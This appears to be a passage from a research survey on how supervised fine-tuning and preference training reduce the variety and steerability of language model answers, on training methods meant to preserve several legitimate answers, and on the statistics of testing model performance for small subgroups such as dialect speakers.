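A second experiment weakens the evidence that recognition and steerability are linked. Dierking and colleagues trained models on political survey questions towards the views of one demographic group, such as very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability, the ability to give a group's answer, fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition, the ability to identify that answer, rose from 13% to 33%.

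#### Preference training with a divided panel

Dierking and colleagues also trained models on preferences, and found that a model can have a strong default and still be steerable. With the gentlest setting of a direct form of preference training, GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side by default on nearly every question but remained more than 80% steerable. With the strongest setting, steerability fell below 25%.

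The Llama experiment used reinforcement learning with a reward model and varied how much the simulated labelers agreed. At the strongest setting, the model chose the favoured side on 92% of questions when the labels were unanimous and on 93% when a quarter of the labels favoured the other side. With a split of 55 to 45, it chose the majority side on 70%. A reward model that learns from a three-to-one majority usually scores the majority's answer higher, and reinforcement learning then favours that answer almost every time.

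SFT on the same three-to-one labels should instead lead the model to give the majority's answer about 75% of the time. Dierking and colleagues did not test this. All their SFT data were completely one-sided, which few real datasets are, and they ran each configuration only once. Their results show what SFT can do to steerability when the data are this extreme, but not how much steerability a typical assistant has lost. Earlier work they cite on Spectrum Tuning, a training method meant to preserve variety, found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models.

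### Predicting how people divide

Another way to look for lost variation is to ask models how a group of people would answer a question, then compare the prediction with real answers. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets for this purpose, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality tests. They scored 45 models:

score = 100 × (1 − distance between prediction and real answers / distance between an even split and real answers)

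The distance is the share of answers that would have to move from one option to another for the two distributions to match. The researchers average the second distance over each dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that always predicts an even split scores about 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, but it dates from early 2025 and newer models may do better.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people's answers became more varied, and disappeared at about 0.8 on a scale where 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means an even split. With two options, 0.8 is roughly a 76% to 24% split. On questions that divided people more evenly than that, the instruction-tuned models did worse than the base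 models. The correlation between disagreement and benefit was −0.94 when questions were grouped and averaged, but individual questions varied much more.

Hu and colleagues read a base model's prediction from the probabilities it gave to the options, but asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages. They did this because every instruction-tuned model they tested did much worse when they read its probabilities instead, and many scored below zero. An instruction-tuned model can therefore often describe a range of opinion that its own answers would not show.

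#### Which stage did the damage?

Instruction-tuned models have usually been through several stages, so the 13 comparisons can't isolate SFT. For OLMo 2, an earlier family from the Allen Institute, Hu and colleagues also tested the versions in between:

| Size | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
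| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

The score fell at SFT for models of every size. Some of that fall may come from a change in how the models were tested, made at the same point. Preference training then raised the score of the two larger models and lowered that of the smallest.

Hu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for concentrating on a single best answer. The OLMo 2 scores fit that explanation poorly, since two of the three models improved after SFT. However, the scores cover all questions, including those on which people agree. Preference training might have made the models better at following the test's instructions while narrowing their predictions on disputed questions. Hu and colleagues found effects of this kind in a statistical analysis of instruction tuning as a whole, where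 less varied predictions subtracted 1.7 points but other improvements added 6.5.

### Why fine-tuning narrows some models and not others

These losses seem to conflict with the survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, in which SFT brought three overly repetitive models close to the human level of variety. But Klypa and Cherednichenko found that SFT narrowed the range of answers across several models and benchmarks.

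The findings conflict partly because Karouzos and colleagues compare models with the base model, while Skobelev and colleagues compare them with people. Suppose a base model gives five distinct answers to a question and qualified people give three. SFT that reproduced the people's answers perfectly would take the model from five to three. The first comparison would show a 40% loss of variation, and the second would show none.

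The training data explain much of the rest, because SFT moves a model towards the variety of its reference responses. Skobelev and colleagues trained on the answers of many survey respondents, while the Think models trained mostly on the output of two teachers. This explanation also fits the Instruct line, whose diversity rose when a model that had learned from two teachers then trained on data from more sources. It fits Dierking and colleagues' experiments too, where every reference response took the same side and the models soon did the same.

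Further support comes from Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Hu and colleagues found that it scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 1.2 for the base model, and that it kept the base model's strength on questions that divide people. They tested both models in the same way, so this comparison is cleaner than those with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The ordinary instruction-tuned version scored higher overall, at 16.6, because it did very well on questions where people agree.

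The evidence that data composition caused the differences in Olmo 3 is indirect. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure how varied the training responses were, but inferred it from the number of teachers. The two datasets also differ in other ways. Only one contains reasoning, and only the Instruct data train the model to call software tools. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct experiments on data composition to future work. The closest to such an experiment is Amin and colleagues' comparison of ways to select responses from the same pool of candidates.

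None of these teams fine-tuned a general assistant on long answers from many different people and then followed it through preference training. The Olmo results suggest that any added variety might not last. Broader SFT data left the Instruct model much more varied than the Think model, but preference training removed most of that advantage, and after reinforcement learning the Instruct model was slightly less varied than the Think model. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data can change when a model loses variety, but that how much variety remains at the end may depend on the training methods that follow.

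### Which losses are desirable?

Variety has no value when it consists of mistakes. The finished Think model solved 93% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, which helps a user who has one problem to solve. Extra variety is also a mistake on questions where people agree. If 95% of a group would give the same answer, a model that predicts only 60% would give it is wrong.

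The loss of variation is harder to judge for stories. GPT-4.1 mini rated the finished Olmo models' stories above the base model's in about 97% of comparisons, but the number of effectively distinct stories among 16 on one prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6. That is an improvement for someone who wants a single story, but a teacher whose 30 students all use the same prompt will probably receive many similar ones.

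On contested topics, a narrow default can be acceptable if users can override it. A developer might reasonably choose a cautious default for health advice, or decide that the assistant should not volunteer political opinions. Losing steerability is much harder to justify, because people who disagree with the default then can't get what they ask for.

Developers may still want a model to refuse to adopt some perspectives, such as that of someone planning an attack. But a model can refuse to express a view and still recognise it and estimate how common it is. Hu and colleagues found that when predicting people's answers about conspiracy theories and manipulative behaviour, even the best models were often less accurate than simply assuming that people divide equally among the answers. They suspect that safety training is partly responsible. A model that can't make these estimates is no use to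 a health department that wants to know how many people believe a false rumour about a vaccine.

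## How can training keep several legitimate answers?

Before choosing a training method, a developer has to decide what the model should do with several legitimate answers. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three aims:

- Overton pluralism. The model presents the range of reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
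- Steerable pluralism. The model adopts a particular perspective when the prompt asks for it.
- Distributional pluralism. Over many responses, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen group of people does.

Their example is whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

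| Aim | How the model would answer |
|---|---|
| Overton | Every user gets all three positions, with reasons for each. |
| Steerable | A user who asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first gets an answer that follows from that priority, perhaps an expansion with exemptions. |
| Distributional | Of 100 users, about 50 get a case for broad expansion, 30 a case for exemptions and 20 a case for current access. |

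A model can achieve one of these aims and miss the others. For example, if its answers match the 50/30/20 split, each user still sees only one view. A model can also seem more successful than it is. A response that lists broad expansion, exemptions and a ban on all private cars covers two of the residents' three positions and adds one that none of them holds. A model asked to answer as an elderly resident may change its answer merely by repeating a stereotype about elderly people.

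Ordinary SFT could serve the Overton aim if labelers wrote reference responses that set out several positions. The experiments below do not test this. Most test ways to match a distribution of answers or simply to increase output diversity.

### Keeping the spread of labels

For short answers, the simplest method is to train on soft labels. In one Pew Research Center survey question, 54% of respondents said that more spending on education should be a top priority for the federal government, 34% called it important but not a top priority, 8% called it a lower priority, and 4% opposed it. A majority vote would make "top priority" the only reference response. With a soft label, the model trains on all four shares, and its cross-entropy loss is lowest when its probabilities match them.

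In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tested soft labels with about 1,500 Pew questions and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Jo measured how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match the public's. On questions left out of training, soft labels reduced this distance to 0.13, from an average of 0.22 for the original model. Choosing the best single sampling temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17. Training on one topic, such as politics, usually improved predictions on others, such as trust in institutions.

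The training lowered the model's scores in almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo reports from MMLU, the general knowledge test. Jo also trained a copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books. That copy did better on MMLU, but it often told jokes without the punchline and broke off about a third of its stories early, probably because it had learned to keep every answer as short as a contestant's. Soft labels also require many people's answers to each question, which few SFT datasets have.

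#### One model output per labeler

A soft label records the share of labelers who gave each answer, but not who they were. If one labeler consistently reads sarcasm as offensive, the percentages don't reveal that pattern. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran built a hate speech classifier that preserves this information by predicting each labeler's answer separately.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, extended the idea to written explanations. They used two datasets, each with four labelers who gave both a label and a reason. They fine-tuned a separate set of added parameters on each labeler's work. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, a small Qwen model fine-tuned this way matched the intended labeler's label 64% of the time, compared with 55% for a model given 50 of the labeler's past answers and a written profile in its prompt.

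The explanations were harder to tell apart. The researchers had another model compare a generated answer with the real answers of all four labelers and pick the labeler it most resembled. The model picked the intended labeler 30% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected by chance. On the other dataset, where people rated how closely two questions matched in meaning, it picked correctly 51% of the time.

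This approach suits small, stable teams because each new labeler requires another set of parameters and a history of labels to train it on. The researchers had hundreds of labels from each person. When they tried to save storage by using one shared set of parameters and giving the model the labeler's number, it was much worse at distinguishing the four people. Developers would also need labelers' consent, since a model that imitates someone's judgements may reveal things about them.

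### Several responses per prompt

Soft labels do not work for long responses because nobody can list every possible essay and assign each one a probability. A developer can instead pair each prompt with several different responses. This reduces the problem of one response standing for all the valid ones, but the money spent on extra responses could have bought more prompts.

Amin and colleagues work out how to divide the budget. They start from how precisely a dataset measures a model's loss. With N prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the measured loss is

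V_prompt/N + V_response/(N × K).

V_prompt is how much the average loss varies between prompts, and V_response is how much the loss varies between responses to the same prompt. Adding responses reduces only the part of the variance that comes from V_response.

If a prompt costs C_prompt and a response costs C_response, a budget B buys B/(C_prompt + K × C_response) prompts. Substituting this for N makes the variance proportional to

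(V_prompt + V_response/K) × (C_prompt + K × C_response),

which is lowest at

K* = √((V_response/V_prompt) × (C_prompt/C_response)).

Suppose that the variance between responses is half the variance between prompts, and that a prompt costs 32 times as much as a response. Then K* = √(0.5 × 32) = 4. The table shows what a developer could buy for the price of 1,000 prompts with one response each.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Total responses | Variance, relative to one response per prompt |
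|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 971 | 1,941 | 86% |
| 4 | 917 | 3,667 | 82% |
| 8 | 825 | 6,600 | 86% |
| 16 | 688 | 11,000 | 100% |

Giving up 83 prompts is worthwhile if each remaining prompt gets four responses. With 16 responses per prompt, the loss of prompts cancels the benefit.

K* is the best number for measuring the loss, but it does not guarantee that every view appears. If 10% of qualified people recommend Java as a first programming language, there is a 66% chance (0.9^4) that four randomly chosen responses will leave it out.

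#### Tests on seven models

Amin and colleagues fine-tuned seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on an instruction dataset, with between 1 and 16 randomly chosen responses per prompt. For every model, the loss on unseen reference responses fell steadily as the number of responses per prompt increased. At its lowest, the loss was 0.071 to 0.161 below its value with one response, depending on the model, so the models typically gave each token of an unseen response a 7% to 17% higher probability. The models' own responses also became more similar to the unseen ones, but this levelled off at around 8 to 16 responses per prompt.

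They also tested whether the variance ratio predicts where extra responses help. In a dataset of programming contests, the ratio of V_response to V_prompt was 1.1, and using two responses instead of one lowered the loss by 10.1%. In two datasets with ratios below 0.14, the loss fell by less than 2%. These results fit the theory, but the test covered only four datasets.

These experiments added responses without removing prompts, so the models also had more text to learn from. They show that extra responses help, but not that they are a better use of a fixed budget than extra prompts. Amin and colleagues tested a fixed budget only in a simulation, where the best number of responses was close to K*.

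#### Why the best-scoring responses are a poor choice

Keeping several responses does not remove the bias from choosing them by reward. In the earlier example, where 10% of the candidates recommend Java and the reward model scores them slightly higher, the four top-scoring responses out of 64 would usually all recommend Java. Amin and colleagues prove that, as the number of candidates grows, training on the top-scoring responses comes to depend only on the kind of answer that dominates the highest scores, and other valid answers drop out no matter how common they were.

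A compromise is to choose responses one at a time, favouring those that score well and differ from the ones already chosen. In the researchers' tests, models trained this way produced answers closest to the unseen reference answers. But unlike random selection, this method changes the proportions of different answers, and it works only if the software that compares responses detects the differences that matter. For example, the software may treat two essays on car-free streets as similar because they use nearly the same words, even though they reach opposite conclusions.

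#### Learning the next word from forty people

Few datasets contain many human responses to the same prompt. One exception is the Provo Corpus, in which an average of 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in short passages. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) used it to compare training on everyone's guesses with training on the most common guess. For Mistral-7B, an instruction-tuned model, they repeated each prompt once for every person's guess. They measured how much probability would have to move for the model's guesses to match people's.

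| Training of Mistral-7B | Distance from people's guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 0.812 |
| The word in the original passage | 0.805 |
| The most common guess | 0.563 |
| All the guesses | 0.499 |
| Two halves of the human group compared with each other | 0.443 |

Two groups of people differ by 0.443 because each group is small, so a model could hardly do better. Most of Mistral's improvement came from training on the most common guess. Adding the rarer guesses closed about half of the remaining distance to 0.443. In GPT-2, a much smaller model, the rarer guesses made almost no difference (0.550 compared with 0.556).

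Groot and colleagues also tested factual questions with one right answer. After training on all the guesses, Mistral gave the right answer less often. The model may have learned to vary its answers even when a question has only one right answer.

### Changing the loss

If each prompt has only one response and a developer can't afford more, they can also replace cross-entropy with a different loss. GEM, SED-SFT and TOFU all weaken the push towards the reference response where the model already favours it, to keep more of the alternatives the model learned in pretraining.

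#### GEM

Li and colleagues start with a simple rule in which training moves probability from the model's most probable answer to the reference answer, and stops once the reference answer is the most probable. A model that already prefers Python would therefore learn nothing from another reference response recommending Python, and JavaScript and Java would keep their probabilities.

The practical version of GEM is more gradual. It computes each training step from a sharpened version of the model's probabilities, in which likely answers become likelier. Suppose a model gives Python, JavaScript and Java probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the reference response recommends Python. With a common degree of sharpening (β = 0.7), the sharpened probabilities are 69%, 26% and 5%. GEM then raises Python's score by 0.31, compared with 0.40 in standard fine-tuning, and lowers Java's by 0.05 instead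 of 0.10.

Li and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with GEM scored 5 points higher in chat and 8 points higher in programming than one trained with cross-entropy when they sampled repeatedly from each model and chose among the results. The GEM model often reached the same score with half as many samples. It also lost much less of its earlier abilities.

Klypa and Cherednichenko later proved that GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy computed at a different temperature. With unlimited GEM training on answers in the proportions 60/30/10, the model would learn proportions of roughly 53/32/15, the same result as raising the temperature to 1.43 after ordinary training. If every reference response recommended Python, the model would still end up recommending Python 100% of the time. GEM's practical advantage therefore depends on stopping training well before the model reaches that limit.

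#### SED-SFT

At most points in a mathematical solution, only one token makes sense, and encouraging variety there produces mistakes. In *SED-SFT*, Chen and colleagues therefore leave cross-entropy unchanged wherever the model's top two or three tokens hold most of the probability. At the remaining positions, about 30% of tokens in their best configuration, they add a penalty of (p − ½)², which grows as the reference token's probability p moves away from one half.

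They fine-tuned two models and then gave both reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table shows average scores on eight mathematics tests.

| Model and loss | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, cross-entropy | 43.3 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, SED-SFT | 42.3 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.2, cross-entropy | 22.3 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.2, SED-SFT | 22.0 | 37.7 |

SED-SFT was slightly worse at first and better at the end, as expected if reinforcement learning works better with more varied attempts to select from. But the gain depends heavily on the settings. Applying the penalty to 20% or 50% of Llama's tokens instead of 30% reduced the advantage over cross-entropy to less than 0.1 points. GEM ended below cross-entropy on both models. The tests cover only mathematics, so they provide no evidence about contested questions.

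#### TOFU

Klypa and Cherednichenko's loss, TOFU, combines GEM with a weight that focuses training on reference tokens to which the model assigns low probability. They trained six models on the same instruction data with different losses and had each model answer short prompts several times. The table gives averages over the six models. Overlap measures the words and phrases shared between answers on a scale from 0 to 100, so lower values mean more variety. Another language model rated quality from 0 to 5.

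| Loss | Overlap between answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 25.9 | 4.0 |
| TOFU | 20.9 | 4.0 |

TOFU recovered most of the variety in wording with a small loss of quality, but the loss was larger in mathematics. On the GSM8K word problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with TOFU solved 88.0% of problems in at least one of several attempts, compared with 81.7% after cross-entropy training. But the share of individual attempts that were right fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. TOFU therefore helps a developer who can check many attempts, but a user who asks only once is more likely to get a wrong answer.

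None of these losses distinguishes good alternatives from bad ones. If the base model sometimes recommends HTML as a programming language, a loss that protects alternatives will protect HTML as well as Java. With a single reference response, the practical forms of all three losses still push its probability towards 1, though more gently than cross-entropy does. They preserve some of what the model learned before fine-tuning, but they do not train it to reflect how common each view is.

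### Training on tasks whose answers vary

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) kept the cross-entropy loss but changed the training data. They collected more than 90 tasks in which answers naturally vary, such as predicting one person's survey responses, writing poems in a given format or drawing random numbers. Each training example contains a task description followed by several answers in random order.

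The model usually has only the description when it predicts the first answer, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. It can also use earlier answers to predict later ones, for example by working out what a particular person tends to think. The same format therefore trains a model both to match a distribution and to be steerable.

The researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to base versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. They compared the models' probabilities with target distributions in seven datasets held out of training, for a total of 21 comparisons. Spectrum Tuning brought the model closer to the target than its base version in 10 comparisons, made no clear difference in 10 and moved it further away in one. The ordinary instruction-tuned versions were further from the target than the base models in 20 of the 21.

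The models also produced a wider range of valid answers. On 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check, Gemma gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts after Spectrum Tuning. The base and instruction-tuned versions averaged at most 6.2 when given the same descriptions.

Sorensen and colleagues then tested which parts of the method mattered. When they trained only on the first answer in each example, which is close to ordinary SFT, the models matched the target distributions just as well but were worse at generating varied answers from examples in the prompt. When they replaced the varied tasks with the same amount of data from tasks with one right answer, the models matched the target distributions clearly less well. Most of the improvement in matching distributions therefore came from the data, which agrees with the survey experiments by Skobelev, Fithian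 and Han.

Spectrum Tuning does not produce a finished assistant, because its models did worse on general tests than instruction-tuned versions and often ignored precise instructions, such as to answer in five words. They gave more distinct valid answers than the base model on one set of open-ended chat prompts, but not on another. Sorensen and colleagues leave open how to combine the method with a good chat assistant, so a developer might have to keep a separate model for tasks that need variety.

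### Setting a target share for each perspective

Later reinforcement learning can undo the variety that SFT preserves, because a small difference in reward can drive one perspective almost to zero. Dierking and colleagues propose controlling this directly with stance-distribution matching. It belongs to reinforcement learning, so a developer would use it after SFT:

1. The developer chooses a dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism, and decides how often answers should fall at each point on a scale from 1 to 7.
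2. A language model identifies the training prompts to which that dimension is relevant.
3. The model in training writes eight responses to each of these prompts, and another language model rates their positions on the scale.
4. Training rewards good answers as usual, but also penalises the difference between the recent ratings and the target.

In theory, the final share of each perspective is proportional to

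(share without the target)^(1−α) × (target share)^α,

where α runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the strength of the penalty. Suppose that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce 90% individualist and 10% collectivist answers, and that the target is an even split. With α = 0.5, the result is 75% and 25%. The formula changes only how often each perspective appears. Among collectivist answers, the model should still prefer the ones with the highest reward.

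Ideally, training would control the distribution of answers for each prompt separately, as the formula describes. That would take too many samples, so the practical method combines ratings from all the relevant prompts. A model could then meet a target of an even split by always giving the individualist answer to questions about work and the collectivist answer to questions about family. Dierking and colleagues think a target across prompts is more natural, since few users ask the same question repeatedly. But in that case, a user who asks about work would never see the collectivist answer.

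The targets they tested also gave the neutral point on the scale a share of zero, so training on them discourages an answer that weighs both sides equally, which Overton pluralism would often require. A developer could choose a different target, but these experiments show that pursuing one aim can work against another.

The evidence is preliminary. In two trials with one Llama model, the method moved answers closer to the target on one dimension while ordinary rewards shaped another. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether the trained models were more steerable. The method also requires a second model to rate dozens of responses at every step, and that model's mistakes about what counts as individualist become part of the training.

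### Perspectives that the data lack

All of these methods depend on answers that people or models have already given. Soft labels redistribute probability among the options on a survey. Multi-response training selects from a set of candidates, and the modified losses protect alternatives to which the base model already gave high probability. If residents with limited mobility would propose an arrangement for car-free streets that isn't in the survey, no weighting of the existing options will produce it. Wu and Bodhwani point out that people giving feedback can't choose a viewpoint that is not among the candidates, so a dataset can include many kinds of people but only a few opinions.

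A base model may have learned a view from its pretraining text that is missing from the fine-tuning data, and steering can sometimes elicit it. But without people who hold that view, a developer can't check whether the model expresses it faithfully. To fill the gap, the developer has to recruit labelers who can add their own answers instead of only choosing between existing ones.

### Why frequencies suit opinions better than facts

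Training a model to match a population's answers makes sense when the question is about what people prefer. On factual questions, it makes the model repeat people's mistakes as often as people make them. If 30% of survey respondents believe that antibiotics cure colds, a model trained to match them would tell three in ten users that they do. Surveying more people would give a more precise estimate of that percentage, but the model would still repeat the mistake.

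The same survey can supply the reference response when a prompt asks what people believe. A model asked what share of the public believes that antibiotics cure colds should answer 30%. Developers can include such questions in the training data and also train the model to answer correctly when asked whether antibiotics cure colds.

Experiments by Groot and colleagues and by Jo also found that training on varied answers could make a model worse at questions with one right answer, even though neither trained a model on popular misconceptions. Developers therefore need to separate prompts with several legitimate answers from those with one, or include enough factual examples to preserve accuracy. Some prompts have parts that allow several answers and parts that allow only one. A mathematics problem may have several good methods but only one correct result, and a question about a vaccine may combine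 settled evidence with a personal decision. When the evidence is uncertain, it is usually better for a model to abstain from a definite answer than to give each user one at random.

### Who chooses the population?

A target split such as 50/30/20 depends on whom the developer counts. For a question about car-free streets, the developer could count all residents, people who live on the affected streets, or everyone who travels into the city. The same survey can also produce different targets for the whole country and for people over 65. In practice, the developer makes this choice, often by using existing surveys.

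The choice also determines how often users encounter minority views. If 2% of the population holds a view, a model that matches the population exactly will express it to one user in 50. A developer could instead give every perspective equal weight, but then the result depends on how the developer divides them. Each of the three positions on car-free streets would get a third. If the developer splits "exemptions" into exemptions for deliveries and exemptions for residents, there are four positions, and the two that favor exemptions get half the weight between them.

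Dividing people into smaller groups makes the target more specific but leaves fewer people to estimate it from. A survey of 1,000 people may include only a handful of women over 65 who belong to a particular religion, too few for reliable percentages. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the size of each group and checking that finer divisions improve predictions. They also warn against training a model to exaggerate differences between groups that mostly agree.

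A model can match a population's overall answers and still be wrong about every group within it. Suppose half of a city's residents own cars, and 20% of owners and 80% of non-owners support car-free streets, so overall support is 50%. A model that attributes 80% support to owners and 20% to non-owners would also predict 50% overall, and a developer who checked only the total would find no error.

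## How can testing reveal a failure that affects only one group?

A correct total can hide errors about every group within it, and the same is true of ordinary test scores. Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 1,000 questions, 950 in standard English and 50 in a dialect. The model answers 92% of the standard questions correctly but only 70% of the dialect questions. Its overall score is

(950 × 0.92 + 50 × 0.70) / 1,000 = 90.9%.

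The model's overall score is only 1.1 points below its score on standard English. Even if the model got every dialect question wrong, its overall score would still be 87.4%. Subgroup evaluation, which means reporting results separately for each group, dialect, language or use, would reveal the gap between standard English and the dialect.

### How many questions a group needs

The 70% is only an estimate, because another 50 dialect questions would probably give a different score. The usual 95% interval for a share p measured on n questions is

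p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Dialect questions | 95% interval around a score of 70% |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 points |
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 200 | ±6 points |
| 900 | ±3 points |

Fifty questions are enough to show that this model does worse on the dialect, because the interval for the 22-point gap runs from about 9 to 35 points. They would be almost useless for detecting a three-point loss, which is about what Yang measured for GPT-5.5 on African American English.

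Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. If dialect questions remained 5% of the test, the developer would need 18,000 questions to include 900 in dialect. It takes less work to write extra dialect questions and give them less weight in the overall score.

The usual formula, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), also makes small samples look more precise than they are. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals...*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small tests. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model correctly answers every question on a 20-question test, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model's accuracy were certain to be 100%.

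Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 84% to 100% for that perfect score and 56% to 81% for 35 correct answers out of 50. They also warn against relying on the size of the whole benchmark. If only 50 of a test's 10,000 questions are in dialect, the test measures performance on the dialect no more precisely than those 50 would alone.

### Combinations of groups

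A failure may affect only older speakers of one dialect, or only their medical questions. Four dialects, three age groups, two genders and five kinds of task make 120 combinations. A test of 1,000 questions would have about eight for each combination, and a score of 70% on eight questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±32 points.

*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) evaluates models that read ultrasound images of the heart. The interval around the accuracy estimate was 21.1 percentage points wide for white patients, but between 66.6 and 100 points wide for other racial and ethnic groups, and an interval 100 points wide includes every possible accuracy.

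Some measures of disparity can fail to produce a usable number. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often models chose a favourable outcome for people with different combinations of race and social class. For all but one model, favourable outcomes were so rare and unevenly spread that the measure had no finite value.

Gaps can also widen as groups get narrower. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) uses a ratio that equals 1 when groups receive favourable predictions equally often. On a task about anxiety, one model's ratio fell from about 0.83 for single groups to below 0.72 for combinations of five attributes. The drop may reflect worse results for people in several disadvantaged groups, but smaller groups also produce more extreme figures by chance.

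Developers can't test every combination of attributes, so they have to choose which ones to test. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for subgroup analysis, lets them set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes they combine. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends combining the two or three attributes that matter most to the decision. It also warns that a group of thirty respondents can't support a strong claim in either direction. A good score for a tiny group therefore doesn't show that the model serves that group well.

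### Choosing the groups and reporting the worst result

Developers should choose the groups before they see any results. Otherwise they could keep dividing the data until a gap appears, or merge two groups to hide a gap. They can record the groups, the number of questions for each, and the size of gap that would count as a failure in a written plan.

They also have to decide how to summarise the results. In the opening example, counting every question equally gives 90.9%, counting both groups equally gives 81%, and reporting only the worst group gives 70%. Wu and Bodhwani argue that none of these methods is always right. The first measures how well the model does on the average question, while the last measures how well it does for the group it serves worst.

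When a developer tests many groups, chance tends to push the lowest score below the model's true accuracy for that group. If a model has a true accuracy of 90% for each of 20 groups and the developer tests each group with 50 questions, the lowest of the 20 scores will average about 81.5%. A worst-group score therefore needs a confidence interval and, ideally, a second test of the same group.

### Matched pairs

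If dialect speakers in a test ask harder questions than other users, their lower score may be due to the questions rather than the dialect. Testers can remove this problem by giving the model a matched pair, which is two versions of the same question that differ only in dialect. Pan and colleagues tested models this way.

Matching also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model answers 300 questions in standard English and then the same questions in dialect. It gets 276 right in standard English. In dialect it loses 15 of those and gains 3 others, for a total of 264, which is a gap of 4 percentage points. If the scores came from separate sets of 300 questions, the interval around the gap would be about ±4.8 points, and the true gap could easily be zero. With matched pairs, the interval is about ±2.7 points, because the questions that the model gets right in both versions or wrong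 in both cancel out and only the 18 changed answers affect the gap.

Matched pairs can't reveal problems with questions that only dialect speakers ask. They also depend on the quality of the rewriting, because a careless translation can change the meaning as well as the dialect.

### Conditional Dialect Group Invariance

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* deals with faulty translations through a measure called conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI). This builds on a simpler measure, DGI, which is the share of tweets that a model labels the same way (positive, negative or neutral) in African American English and in standard English. A low DGI score could mean that the model treats the dialect differently, or that the translator changed the tweets' meaning.

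To separate the two, the researchers also have the model label each tweet's back-translation into African American English, which Gemini made from the standard English version. If the first translation turned an angry tweet into a mild one, the back-translation will probably be mild too, and a model should label it differently from the original. The researchers discard such tweets. The formula is

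cDGI = Pr(label of original = label of standard version | label of original = label of back-translation),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

A second safeguard addresses back-translations that remain close to standard English. If the test kept only tweets whose label stayed the same after such a back-translation, it would select tweets on which dialect makes little difference, and the model would look fairer than it is. Three native speakers therefore checked 2,000 examples, and cDGI uses only those whose back-translations they judged natural.

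The table gives the results for all six models. The middle column is a rough estimate. It is the share of tweets on which all three labels matched, divided by cDGI.

| Model | Same label in both dialects (DGI) | Same label for original and back-translation | cDGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 84.9% | About 97% | 86.6% |
| Phi-4 | 81.4% | About 95% | 82.7% |
| Mistral | 79.5% | About 92% | 81.5% |
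| Phi-3 | 78.0% | About 96% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 49.1% | About 52% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 46.8% | About 53% | 52.5% |

cDGI is only slightly higher than DGI, so the researchers conclude that translation errors explain little of the disagreement. For the first four models, the middle column supports a real effect of dialect. Gemma kept its label on about 97% of tweets when Gemini reworded them within the dialect, but on only 85% when the wording changed to standard English.

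The evidence is much weaker for DeepSeek and Llama, which changed their labels about as often within the dialect as between dialects. They may simply be sensitive to any rewording. Another useful control would be to paraphrase each standard version in standard English and count how often the label changes.

The guards also make the results less precise. The 95% interval is less than one point either way for DGI but about three points for cDGI, because the native speakers checked only part of the collection. None of the three speakers came from the American South. The measure also tests consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that labeled every tweet neutral would score 100%.

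### Groups that nobody named

Testing groups chosen in advance can't reveal a failure in a group that nobody thought of. Researchers call such groups within a dataset hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that detects a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The model scored 0.87 overall on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

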